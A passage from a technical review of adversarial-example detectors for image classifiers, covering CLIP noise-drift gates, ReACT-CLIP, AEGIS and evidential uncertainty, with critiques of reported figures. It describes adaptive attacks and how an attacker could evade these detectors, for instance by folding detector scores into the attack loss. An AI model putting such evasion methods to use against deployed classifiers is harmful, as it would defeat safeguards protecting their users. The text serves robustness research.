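| Both combined | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.912 |

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, the combined score did worse than either score alone. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the combined score's AUROC against PGD was 0.907 on CIFAR-10 and 0.845 on CIFAR-100.

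The near-perfect AutoAttack result is also hard to reconcile with the detection rates. Yun and colleagues report that, at a budget of 8/255, the detector caught 88.9% of AutoAttack images at a 5% false alarm rate and 93.9% at a 50% rate. A detector that misses 6% of attacks at a 50% false alarm rate cannot have an AUROC above 0.97, so the two experiments presumably counted different images.

The detector is lightweight, adding 1.49 times the classifier's parameters. But because it is trained only on clean images, it also flags some other unfamiliar images. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it flagged 5.2% of brightened images and 6.5% of blurred ones, but 35.0% of noisy images and 78.8% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on images with the same kind of damage brought all four rates to about 5%, but this requires the defender to know what kind of damage to expect.

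### Adaptive attacks on the combined score

Yun and colleagues attacked the combined score on CIFAR-10 by adding it to the attack's loss, replacing its ranks with a smooth approximation. At a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, robust accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight given to the detector in the loss. The attack was strongest with the largest weight they tried at every false alarm rate, so a larger weight might strengthen it further.

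They compare this with 19.5% for BEYOND under its own adaptive attack, and point out that their detector reaches 44.5% to 54.3% at a 25% false alarm rate. However, He and colleagues normally set their thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate, where the two detectors are about equal. Under the orthogonal attack, the newer detector did better at 8/255 (33.7% against 13.8%) but worse at 0.01 (75.4% against 88.4%).

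The evidence for combining the tests is mixed here too. Under the orthogonal attack at 8/255, robust accuracy was about 17% when attacker and defender used only one of the two scores, half of what it was when they used both. But when Yun and colleagues attacked each score through the loss, at a 50% false alarm rate, robust accuracy was 75.6% with recovery testing alone, 68.5% with the combination and 46.5% with logit-layer testing alone.

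They also measured the conflict between fooling the classifier and passing recovery testing. On images that had already fooled the classifier under plain PGD, the gradients for raising the classification loss and for lowering the recovery score had a median cosine of −0.76 and opposed each other in 99.8% of cases. The gradients of the two detector scores were nearly unrelated, with a median cosine of −0.05. On clean images, the cosine between the classification and recovery gradients was only −0.03, which leaves open whether an attack could take a different route from the start and avoid the conflict found at the end of plain PGD.

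### Copies at one layer, or layers within one input

BEYOND compares many copies of an input at a single layer, so it misses an attack whose effect survives every transformation. Recovery testing compares a single input's features across many layers, so it misses an attack whose features are consistent from early to late layers, even if a slight blur would disrupt them. Logit-layer testing uses both multiple copies and multiple layers. In AEGIS, Boughdiri and colleagues compare copies at an early and a middle layer.

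An attacker could try to beat recovery testing by making the features at every layer resemble those of a real image of the wrong class. Yun and colleagues do not report such an attack, though Kaya and colleagues had already matched features at all layers at once to evade detectors that inspect batches.

Comparing layers directly is awkward because they usually have different numbers of features. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing the input's features at successive layers with the average for each class at the same layers. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) converts the features of four layers into lists of 128 numbers and computes the cosine similarity between every pair. A small network then uses the pattern of similarities to detect attacks. Unlike the two detectors above, it learns from attacked images. The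 method is meant to let a defender reuse a detector after replacing the classifier. Under attacks on both the classifier and the detector, the transferred detector had a higher overall AUROC than one trained from scratch.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked two detectors that use a classifier's internal features. One applied logistic regression to the activations, and the other measured the distance from the usual features of each class. At a budget of 8/255, between 97% and 100% of successful attacks evaded them on three datasets. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were 0.030 and 0.006, so the attacked images looked more normal to the detectors than nearly all ordinary ones.

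Their own detector is a second copy of the classifier, which they trained further on attacks designed to fool both copies. It flags an input when the second copy assigns low probability to the first copy's label. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC under adaptive PGD was 0.791, but 57% of attacks still evaded it, and 96% did when the limit applied to the total length of the change. In an ablation, removing the training on adaptive attacks reduced the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010. The training attacks also imitated the internal features of the wrong class, but removing this imitation raised the AUROC to 0.832.

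## CLIP: stable under weak noise, unstable under strong noise

Most of the classifiers above learned a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with captions and can sort pictures into any classes a user names. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of features $f(x)$, and a text encoder turns a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into a list of the same length. CLIP picks the class whose description has features with the highest cosine similarity to $f(x)$.

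CLIP converts similarities to probabilities by dividing them by a temperature, typically 0.01, and applying the softmax function, so small differences in similarity can produce large differences in probability. If cat and dog are the only classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the cat description and 0.25 to the dog description, CLIP gives cat a probability of 88%.

CLIP is easy to fool. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 lowered its average accuracy on 16 datasets from 61.5% to 2.7%. Retraining a model this large on attacked images takes a lot of computation and lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones. Researchers have therefore looked for defences that leave the model unchanged and process each image at test time. Several of these add noise to the image and use the feature drift to decide whether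 to intervene.

### False stability

Earlier work had found that slight noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones. For CLIP, Xing and colleagues found the opposite. They added uniform noise $n$ to each image and measured the drift relative to the length of the original features:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)\|_2}$$

With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, attacked images drifted unusually little. Xing and colleagues called this false stability and used it to trigger a counterattack:

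1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, classify the noisy image.
3. Otherwise, take a few PGD steps that move the features as far as possible from where they started, without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255.
4. Average the changes from all the steps, giving the later ones more weight, and classify the result.

The counterattack needs no label. It tries to get an attacked image out of the wrong class by changing the image so that its features move away from their current values.

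Against attacks with a budget of 1/255, two counterattack steps raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8%. Against attacks with a budget of 4/255, five steps raised average accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6%. The five-step counterattack lowered accuracy on clean images more, especially on ImageNet, where it fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

The trigger also missed many attacks. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased accuracy on attacked images from 28.8% to 52.4%, so a large share of those images must have drifted by more than 0.2. But the higher threshold lowered average clean accuracy across the 16 datasets to 47.8%.

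### The reversal

Xing and colleagues noticed that the drift of attacked images rose disproportionately under stronger noise, but they built their trigger on weak noise. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the drift over a much wider range of noise strengths. They computed it as $\|f(x) - f(\mathcal{T}(x))\|_2$, without dividing by the length of the original features. They used a larger version of CLIP and eight datasets, which cover everyday objects, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and human actions. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255.

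Under weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones on average. As the noise grew, this reversed, and attacked images drifted much more. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise, on ImageNet and four variants of it, on the original CLIP model, and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It also appeared when the attacker ignored the labels and pushed the image's features away from their original position. Strong changes of colour and geometry also made attacked images drift more than clean ones.

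A defender therefore has to know the noise strength before deciding which images look suspicious. If a detector treats high drift as suspicious, weak noise may give it an AUROC below 0.5, and noise near the crossover will barely help it separate clean images from adversarial ones. An experiment on CIFAR-10, described later, also found a reversed signal under faint noise. It is safest to measure the drift of both groups on the model in use, at several noise strengths, before choosing a threshold.

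### Two explanations

To explain the crossover, Malik and colleagues suggest that clean images occupy a broad, connected region of feature space, and that an attack moves an image into a small region away from it. In their account, weak noise leaves the image in that small region, while strong noise moves it out and brings its features a long way back towards those of clean images.

They support this by comparing the features of noisy images with those of clean ones. As the noise rose from 4/255 to 48/255, the features of noisy attacked images became steadily more like those of noisy clean images, in both cosine similarity and distance. Adding noise of up to 48/255 to every image also raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65%.

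These measurements show that strong noise undoes much of the attack, but not that the attacked images were in isolated regions. Suppose strong noise moves a clean image's features by 0.7, and an attack has moved them by 1.0 in a perpendicular direction. If the noise erases the attack's effect, the attacked image's features end up in the same place as the noisy clean image's, which is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.22$ from where they started. The attacked image drifts further because it started further from that endpoint, whatever the shape of the region it started in. The boundary measurements described earlier are also evidence against small isolated pockets.

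To explain false stability, Xing and colleagues approximate the drift under weak noise $n$ by $\|J(x)\,n\|$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. They argue that an attack has already moved the image along the directions in which the features respond most, and that random noise has only a small component in those directions. But the same is true of random noise added to a clean image, so the argument works only if the features respond less strongly at the attacked image.

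Attacked images may well drift faster than clean ones as noise increases if PGD ends near a peak of the loss, where the slope is small. Curvature would then cause most of their drift, at least in the features that affect the loss. Drift caused by slope grows in proportion to the noise, while drift caused by curvature grows with its square. Doubling the noise would therefore roughly double a clean image's drift and roughly quadruple an attacked image's, so an attacked image can drift less than a clean one under weak noise but more under strong noise.

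### A gate for existing defences

Malik and colleagues used the reversal to decide when to apply a defence. Their gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 to the image, runs the encoder once more and measures the drift. If the drift exceeds 0.85, the gate sends the image to the defence. Otherwise, CLIP classifies it as usual. For features of length 1, a drift of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees.

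On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gate's noise has a length of about 21, more than three times the maximum length of 6.1 for an attack with a budget of 4/255. The weak-noise trigger uses uniform noise of up to 2/255, which has a length of about 1.8 and is shorter than a typical attack.

The table shows the results when Malik and colleagues replaced the counterattack's trigger with the gate. For the original trigger, they used noise of up to 2/255, the level at which it worked best.

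| When the counterattack runs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| High drift under strong uniform noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| High drift under strong Gaussian noise | 70.5% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

The gate flagged 9.66% of clean images, compared with more than 25% for the weak-noise trigger. A false alarm rate of 9.66% would still be far too high for a detector that rejects images or alerts a person. Here a false alarm only sends a clean image through an unnecessary correction, and clean accuracy ended up 2.9 points below that of undefended CLIP.

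The gate also seems to have caught nearly all the attacks. CLIP mislabels almost every uncorrected attacked image, so each one the gate missed would have lowered accuracy under attack. That accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than when the counterattack always ran, so the gate must have missed only about 2% of the attacked images that the counterattack could repair.

The gate also helped other defences. One of them, AOM, averages the features of ten noisy copies of an image and moves the image's features towards that average, or past it. With AOM at its strongest setting and using uniform noise, the gate raised clean accuracy from 55.2% to 72.9% but lowered accuracy under attack from 73.9% to 72.6%.

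Malik and colleagues chose the noise strength and threshold that gave the best average of clean and attacked accuracy on the same eight datasets, under the same attack. Xing and colleagues set their threshold using only clean images, which is closer to what a defender can do in practice. The comparison therefore favours the gate somewhat, although Malik and colleagues report that their settings stayed close to the best for other defences and datasets.

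### Adversarial training removes the signal

The gate fails on versions of CLIP trained on attacked images. Malik and colleagues tested two, FARE and DeltaCLIP, and found that clean and attacked images drifted by almost the same amount at every noise strength, and that adding noise no longer restored the true labels.

They take this as support for isolated regions, which adversarial training would remove. The simpler explanation also predicts this result, because adversarial training teaches the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original, so noise has little displacement to undo.

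Under attack, FARE still averaged only 25.9% accuracy and DeltaCLIP 49.9%, and the gate cannot detect the attacks that fooled them. Retraining CLIP for robustness therefore removes the signal the gate relies on, even though many attacks still succeed.

Xing and colleagues had run into the same problem with weak noise. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the drift of clean images by orders of magnitude, so they kept the original encoder only to compute the trigger. With a budget of 1/255, the counterattack raised two fine-tuned models' accuracy under attack by only 2.5 and 2.1 points. It raised the accuracy of FARE, which had remained more sensitive to noise, by 13.9 points.

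### Comparing weak and strong noise

A defender can also measure the drift at both strengths and use the change between them. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, compute

$$r(x) = \frac{d_{\text{high}}(x)}{d_{\text{low}}(x)} - 1$$

where $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ are the drifts under Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05. If a clean image drifts by 0.30 and then 0.36, $r$ is 0.2. If an attacked image drifts by 0.20 and then 0.50, $r$ is 1.5. False stability now helps the defender, because a small $d_{\text{low}}$ makes the ratio larger.

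An earlier defence, Defend-CLIP, used $r$ as a trigger. It worked well against strong attacks, but weakly attacked images and clean images had overlapping values of $r$. ReACT-CLIP therefore adds a second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class probabilities before and after a mild random change that combines a slight geometric distortion, blur, noise and a colour shift. Like the prediction shift, this divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical. The table gives the share of clean images that each trigger left alone and the share of attacked images that it flagged, counting only images that CLIP labelled correctly before the attack.

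| Trigger | Clean | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ alone | 74.22% | 85.15% | 99.87% | 99.99% |
| $r$ plus divergence | 95.44% | 93.24% | 99.76% | 99.98% |

The divergence both lowered the false alarm rate and improved the detection of weak attacks, so the gain does not come only from a different threshold. A weak attack may leave an image close to a decision boundary, where a mild change shifts the probabilities even if the features move little.

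ReACT-CLIP also uses $r$ to set the strength of the correction. When $r$ is higher, it averages the features of noisier copies. As the attack budget rose from 1/255 to 16/255, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%, while the accuracy of Defend-CLIP, which always applies the same correction, fell from 47.4% to 10.6%.

### Traces of the true label

When the counterattack ran on every image, CLIP classified 70.9% of attacked images correctly but only 21.3% of clean ones. The counterattack moves an image's features as far as it can from where they started. A clean image's features usually start in a correct position, so the counterattack acts as another attack. An attacked image's features start in a wrong position, but moving away from it does not by itself explain why they so often end up in the right class.

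Su and Balogh (2025) suggest in *ATAC* that a defence can undo an untargeted attack by estimating the direction in which the attack moved the features and then reversing it. Such an attack raises the loss for the true label, so it moves the features directly away from the true class.

Their own defence does so with five views of the input (a mirror image and four rotations). It computes the vector from each view's features to the input's and checks whether the five vectors point the same way. The vectors scatter for clean images but tend to line up for attacked ones. If their average cosine similarity to the mean vector exceeds 0.85, the defence moves the input's features far back towards those of the views. Under PGD at 4/255, average accuracy on 13 datasets was 80.9%, above the 62.6% undefended CLIP achieves on clean images.

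To test their explanation, Su and Balogh varied how much the attack depended on the true label. The table gives their defence's average accuracy on six of the datasets.

| Attack | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, budget 4/255 | 81.4% |
| Untargeted PGD, budget 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| Untargeted PGD that stops once the label changes | 54.1% |
| Attack on the features, without labels | 37.5% |
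| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

A very large untargeted attack was easier to repair than a small one, and a targeted attack was the hardest to repair. High accuracy under untargeted PGD can therefore overstate how well a defence repairs attacked images in general. The drift signal depends less on this trace, since Malik and colleagues also found the signal with attacks that used no labels.

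Because of the trace, a defence can even be scored as correct on images that CLIP mislabelled before the attack. If an attacker pushes such an image away from its true class, the defence's correction may overshoot and produce the right label. Malik, Aremu and colleagues say that the published evaluations of AOM and Defend-CLIP do not correct for this. In their own tests, they attack only images that CLIP labels correctly.

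### Attackers who know about the defence

All the results so far come from plain attacks. Xing and colleagues outlined an adaptive attack that follows gradients through an approximation of their counterattack, but gave no results for it. Su and Balogh later tested two adaptive attacks on the counterattack, using six datasets and a budget of 4/255. One kept the counterattack from moving the features far, and reduced average accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. The other increased the drift so that the trigger would not fire, and reduced accuracy to 2.8%. Similar attacks on Su and Balogh's own defence reduced its accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2% and 24.3%.

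Other recent defences of this kind have done little to settle the question. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which tailors the counterattack's noise to each image, assumes attackers do not know of any defence. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that the original counterattack is weak even against plain 100-step PGD, and adjusts the counterattack's strength according to how far random changes move the features.

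One method that averages over views kept much of its benefit when the attacker accounted for the averaging. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by a few pixels in each direction, realign the resulting features and average them. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.4% to 55.2%. Accuracy was 52.4% when the attacker could follow gradients through every shifted copy. The method doesn't need to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, so it can help a network in which both respond to noise in the same way.

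Malik and colleagues report no test of the drift gate against an attacker who knows about it, in the paper or its appendices. In the appendix on the scope of their attacks, they say they built every attack against CLIP without a defence. They consider this appropriate because the gate uses noise only for detection and the defences work on the original image. But an attacked image that stays below the gate's threshold goes straight to undefended CLIP, so an attack that fools undefended CLIP only has to evade the gate to succeed.

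An attacker could try to do this by averaging the drift over many random draws of noise and adding that average to the attack's loss. Unlike a flip rate, drift has a usable gradient. The attacker would have to lower the drift under strong noise, whereas Su and Balogh raised it under weak noise to avoid the original trigger. Against ReACT-CLIP, the attacker would have to keep the ratio between the two drifts normal and the class probabilities stable. A budget of 4/255 may not be enough for either, since the gate's noise is much larger than the attack, but tests with plain attacks can't show whether it is.

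## AEGIS: five instability measures in one detector

Most of the detectors described so far rely on one or two signals. Boughdiri and colleagues built AEGIS to combine five measures of instability with a separate network that analyzes the image, and to identify the type of attack as well as detect it. They tested it mainly on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

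### From ten views to five numbers

AEGIS has three stages:

1. A discriminator sorts the image into one of six categories: clean, fast gradient sign, PGD, patch, functional or geometric. A patch attack makes large changes to one small region, a functional attack alters attributes such as texture or material, and a geometric attack rotates, shifts, scales or warps the image.
2. The detector makes ten random views by mirroring, warping, changing the brightness, blurring, masking a random area and compressing. It runs a fixed classifier on the input and the views, then computes the flip rate, prediction inconsistency, layerwise similarity at an early and a middle layer, and mean entropy.
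3. A small network with three hidden layers takes these five numbers and gives a score for each of the six categories, plus an overall uncertainty.

The discriminator comes from a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to evaluate them. It learned from labelled examples of all six categories, including 100,000 attacked images.

### Evidence and uncertainty

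The network in the third stage is an evidential classifier, a design that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced for ordinary image classification. For each of $K$ classes, it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which cannot be negative. The class probabilities and the uncertainty $u$ follow from

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

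With no evidence, $S$ equals $K$, the uncertainty is 1, and every class is equally probable. The table shows three invented inputs to AEGIS's six-category network.

| Evidence (clean, fast gradient sign, PGD, patch, functional, geometric) | $S$ | Probability of PGD | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 20, 0, 1, 0 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 2, 0, 0.1, 0 | 8.4 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 12, 0, 12, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

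PGD is the top category for the first two inputs, but the second has only a tenth as much evidence as the first, so a defender might send it to a person for review. The third input has strong evidence for two contradictory answers. Its uncertainty is only 0.20 because $u$ depends on the total evidence, not on how that evidence is divided.

Evidential networks often fail to become uncertain under direct attack. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four networks of this general type and found that PGD images tended to have about the same uncertainty as the originals. In one example, a network labelled an attacked image of a frog as a deer or a bird, with certainty similar to or greater than that for the original. Two of the four networks were better at detecting images made with the weaker fast gradient sign method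 than PGD images.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved that many common training objectives push an evidential network towards a target that doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so its uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. They concluded that such networks can detect unfamiliar inputs well despite estimating uncertainty poorly. The evidential network in AEGIS takes five numbers as input instead of an image, so a plain attack affects it only indirectly, but its values of $u$ still need testing before anyone relies on them.

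### Results by attack

The test set had 10,000 clean images and 10,000 for each of the five attacks. Boughdiri and colleagues also tried PGD combined with rotation and scaling, which they call a zero-day attack because they left it out of the training data. For the transferred attacks, they attacked a different network, ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, and gave the resulting images to AEGIS, which uses ResNet-18.

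| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.961 |
| PGD | 0.942 |
| Patch | 0.910 |
| Functional | 0.894 |
| Geometric | 0.883 |
| PGD with rotation and scaling | 0.865 |
| Fast gradient sign, transferred | 0.912 and 0.903 |
| PGD, transferred | 0.891 and 0.882 |

The AEGIS paper does not give the attack budget, so these figures are hard to compare with those of other detectors. Its comparison with earlier methods lists each detector's features, such as whether it estimates uncertainty, but gives no detection results.

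The fast gradient sign method was the easiest attack to detect, although it had been the hardest for feature squeezing to detect on photographs. Boughdiri and colleagues credit the instability measures for this result, but the discriminator could also be responsible, since it had trained on examples of this attack.

The zero-day attack combines PGD and geometric attacks, and it was not entirely new to the discriminator, which had trained on both. The combination was still harder to detect than either attack alone. AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool would be better tests of unfamiliar attacks, but Boughdiri and colleagues mention them only briefly, reporting AUROCs of about 0.84 to 0.86. On a version of ImageNet with 128 by 128 pixel images, AEGIS had an overall AUROC of 0.897.

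### The ablation

To find out what each part contributes, Boughdiri and colleagues removed or replaced the parts one at a time.

| Version | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.921 | 90.7% |
| Without the instability measures | 0.887 | 87.4% |
| Without the random views | 0.881 | 87.1% |
| Without the discriminator | 0.875 | 86.2% |
| Ordinary softmax instead of the evidential network | 0.858 | 85.2% |
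| No defence | 0.802 | 82.3% |

Taken at face value, the five measures together add 0.034 to the AUROC and the discriminator adds 0.046. But several results are hard to explain. The five measures are the evidential network's only input, and the paper does not explain what the network received without them. Removing the views, from which the detector computes the measures, lowered the AUROC slightly more than removing the measures themselves. Replacing the evidential network with an ordinary softmax lowered it more than removing all of the network's inputs. The row for no defence also has an AUROC, although without a detector there should be no suspicion score to rank.

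The discriminator's role is unclear too. The step-by-step algorithm computes the discriminator's output first and then never uses it, yet removing the discriminator lowers the AUROC. Elsewhere, Boughdiri and colleagues describe it as a filter that rejects suspicious images before the later stages, which would explain the drop.

A filter of this kind raises a further problem. By itself, the discriminator caught 89.6% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. Used as a simple yes-or-no alarm, it therefore has an AUROC of

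$$\frac{1 + 0.896 - 0.038}{2} = 0.929$$

This is higher than the full detector's 0.921. Suppose the detector ranks everything the discriminator rejects as most suspicious and uses the evidential network to rank the rest. An overall AUROC of 0.921 would then mean that the network's AUROC on the remaining images is about 0.42, worse than guessing. The two results may come from different sets of images, since the paper does not specify which images the discriminator was tested on. Still, the ablation provides little evidence that the instability measures improve on the discriminator.

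The AEGIS paper provides no evidence that five measures are better than one, because it doesn't test a version of the detector with a single measure removed. Some of the measures probably overlap. For example, the inconsistency and the flip rate are equal whenever the input's label is also the most common label among the views. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran a more informative test in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They divided their detector's measurements into groups, one of which covers stability under weak image changes, and tested each group separately. They found that the groups provided complementary information.

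A network trained on several signals may also learn to recognise something other than an attack. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), which the next section covers, a detector learned to recognise image compression.

### Two versions of the measures

The written descriptions of three of the five measures (the flip rate and the two layerwise similarities) do not match their formulas. The flip rate formula counts label changes over all ten views, but the text describes it as a yes-or-no indicator of whether the label changes when the image is mirrored, which would be a much coarser measure.

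The formula for layerwise similarity compares the input's features with the average features of its views, but the text describes comparing each view's features with that average. Suppose a layer has two features, with values (1, 0) for the attacked input and (0, 1) for every view, because the random changes undo the attack each time. The formula gives a similarity of 0, which is a clear warning, but the version in the text gives 1, the value for a perfectly stable image, because the views all agree. Prediction inconsistency also misses this case, so with the version in the text, AEGIS would depend on the flip rate to detect it.

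The sources cited for the measures are about other subjects, so they do not show which versions the experiments used. The citation for entropy, for instance, is to a paper on predicting the hardness of high-entropy alloys.

Mean entropy misses disagreement between confident views, but the flip rate and inconsistency capture it, so AEGIS can still detect it. The mutual information that Smith and Gal recommend would measure this disagreement directly, without extra runs of the classifier.

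The entropies are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. Boughdiri and colleagues report that the evidential network's entropy averages 0.23 on clean images, 1.12 on fast gradient sign method images and 1.45 on PGD images. With six categories and natural logarithms, an average entropy of 1.45 means that the top category's probability averages at most about 0.53. The calibration error, which is the typical gap between the network's probabilities and its accuracy, is reported as only 6.1% on PGD images. Together, these figures would limit accuracy on PGD images to about 59%, but the reported accuracy is 93.0%.

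These may be entropies over the classifier's 200 image classes, which would make them the fifth instability measure. If so, PGD raised the mean entropy, whereas most strong attacks in the earlier studies lowered the entropy of the attacked image. The two findings are compatible, because AEGIS averages over views that may have partly undone the attack.

### A network that names attacks it has never seen

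Boughdiri and colleagues state that they trained the evidential network only on clean images, so that it detects attacks as departures from normal stability. But the network also has to distinguish PGD from a patch attack, which it cannot learn from clean images.

The training objective shows why. They combine a squared error with a penalty on misleading evidence, as Sensoy and colleagues did. For one training example, the squared-error part is

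$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If every example is clean, the network can bring this loss as close to 0 as it likes by giving a huge amount of evidence for "clean" whatever its input. The penalty discourages evidence for any other category. Such a network would call every image clean and be right on one sixth of the test set, or about 17%, compared with the reported 90.7%.

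The network must therefore have had labelled attacks in its training data, or the category must have come from the discriminator. Either would change how to read the results. A network trained on the five test attacks has an advantage over a detector calibrated only on clean images, and its performance on those attacks is weaker evidence of how it would do on new ones.

### Views and evidence in another detector

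A related detector has the kind of step-by-step comparison that AEGIS lacks. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, start with an evidential network that classifies images directly. They run it on several random views, average the values of $e_k + 1$ to get $\bar\alpha_k$, and compute a conflict score $C$. The score rises when the evidence for a class varies between views, or when two classes compete within one view. They then shrink the averages:

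$$\tilde\alpha_k = \bar\alpha_k\, e^{-\delta C}$$

where $\delta$ controls how strongly conflict counts. The class probabilities stay the same, but the uncertainty rises. With six classes, an average $S$ of 30 and $\delta C = 1$, the total falls to 11 and $u$ rises from 0.20 to 0.54. This addresses the weakness in the third example above, where contradictory evidence left the uncertainty low.

The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as the source of unfamiliar images. The detector accepts an image if its uncertainty is low enough. Two versions replace the random views with dropout runs on the unchanged image.

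| Version | Clean images accepted | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network alone | 67.3% | 20.0% |
| Average over random views | 60.5% | 2.35% |
| Average over random views, with conflict | 54.7% | 1.25% |
| Average over dropout runs | 56.7% | 15.2% |
| Average over dropout runs, with conflict | 47.0% | 9.4% |

Averaging over random views provided most of the benefit. Adding the conflict score roughly halved the number of attacks that still went undetected, but the detector also rejected another 6% of clean images. A stricter threshold might have had the same effect. Random views clearly worked better than dropout, since they let through more clean images and fewer attacked ones.

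The results differed by dataset. On photographs of flowers, the full method accepted 1.93% of attacked images and 47.5% of clean ones. R-EDL, a different evidential network, did better without any views, accepting 1.25% of attacked images and 64.8% of clean ones. The attacked images may also differ from the usual kind of adversarial image. In the example Barker and colleagues illustrate, the attacker alters a picture of clothing before giving it to a classifier of handwritten digits, so the detector can succeed partly by recognising an unfamiliar subject.

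### One attack on all five measures

Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, but none of their attacks targets the detector. They list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

Combining measures makes an adaptive attack harder mainly when evading one measure makes the input look more suspicious on another. Yu and colleagues designed their noise and step tests to conflict in this way, although a simple line search still found images that passed both. The five measures in AEGIS do not conflict like this. If an attacked image keeps its wrong label with high confidence in every view, the flip rate and inconsistency are 0, the mean entropy is low, and the features of the views will probably stay similar to those of the input. An attacker could therefore try to evade all five measures at once by averaging over the random changes, as expectation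 over transformation does. The attacker can compute gradients through mirroring, warping, brightness changes, blurring and masking, and needs an approximation only for compression.

The discriminator might be harder to fool at the same time, because it detects visible signs of an attack instead of instability. In the published algorithm, however, the discriminator has no effect on the final answer, so the attacker can ignore it. If a system does use it as a filter, the attacker can add its output to the loss. Carlini and Wagner did this with earlier networks trained to recognise attacked images, and evaded them with only slightly larger changes to the image.

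Boughdiri and colleagues describe AEGIS as suitable for real-time use on small devices, but acknowledge that they have not measured its speed or how much computation it needs. Each image requires eleven runs of the classifier and one of the discriminator, in addition to the small evidential network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report how much computation their detector needs and how well it performs against attackers who know about it.

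## A deepfake contest: image compression mistaken for attack

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on ordinary images straight from a research dataset. In practice, people compress, resize and edit photographs before a classifier receives them. Junghyun Kim, Seunghyun Kim and Jiyoung Woo encountered this problem at ImageCLEF 2026, a contest in which teams sorted 24,404 images into real pictures and deepfakes. Their paper, *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, also describes a separate study of whether existing deepfake classifiers could reveal adversarial inputs.

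### Twenty-four shifts

A deepfake classifier gives each image a probability of being fake. Kim, Kim and Woo noticed that cropping an attacked image undid the attack for some classifiers but not for others. Their detector therefore makes three crops of the image: the central 192 by 192 pixels, a random area of the same size, and the face. It runs eight classifiers on the image and its crops, and records how much each crop shifts each classifier's probability, which gives 24 shifts.

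Single shifts were weak signals. The best had an AUROC of 0.761, and some fell as low as 0.338, meaning they tended to rank attacked and unattacked images in the wrong order. A trained model can still use a reversed signal, and combining all 24 shifts worked much better. Logistic regression reached 0.971, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.981. The forest flagged fewer than 0.5% of unattacked fakes and correctly classified 93.2% of the test images. If half of the test images were adversarial, it caught about 87% of the adversarial ones.

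### False alarms on the contest images

The forest did much worse on the contest's test set. The organisers had not released the images' processing history, so Kim, Kim and Woo estimated each image's JPEG quality, on the usual scale up to 100. JPEG compresses small blocks of an image separately, and they based their estimates on the visible edges between these blocks.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False alarm rate |
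|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
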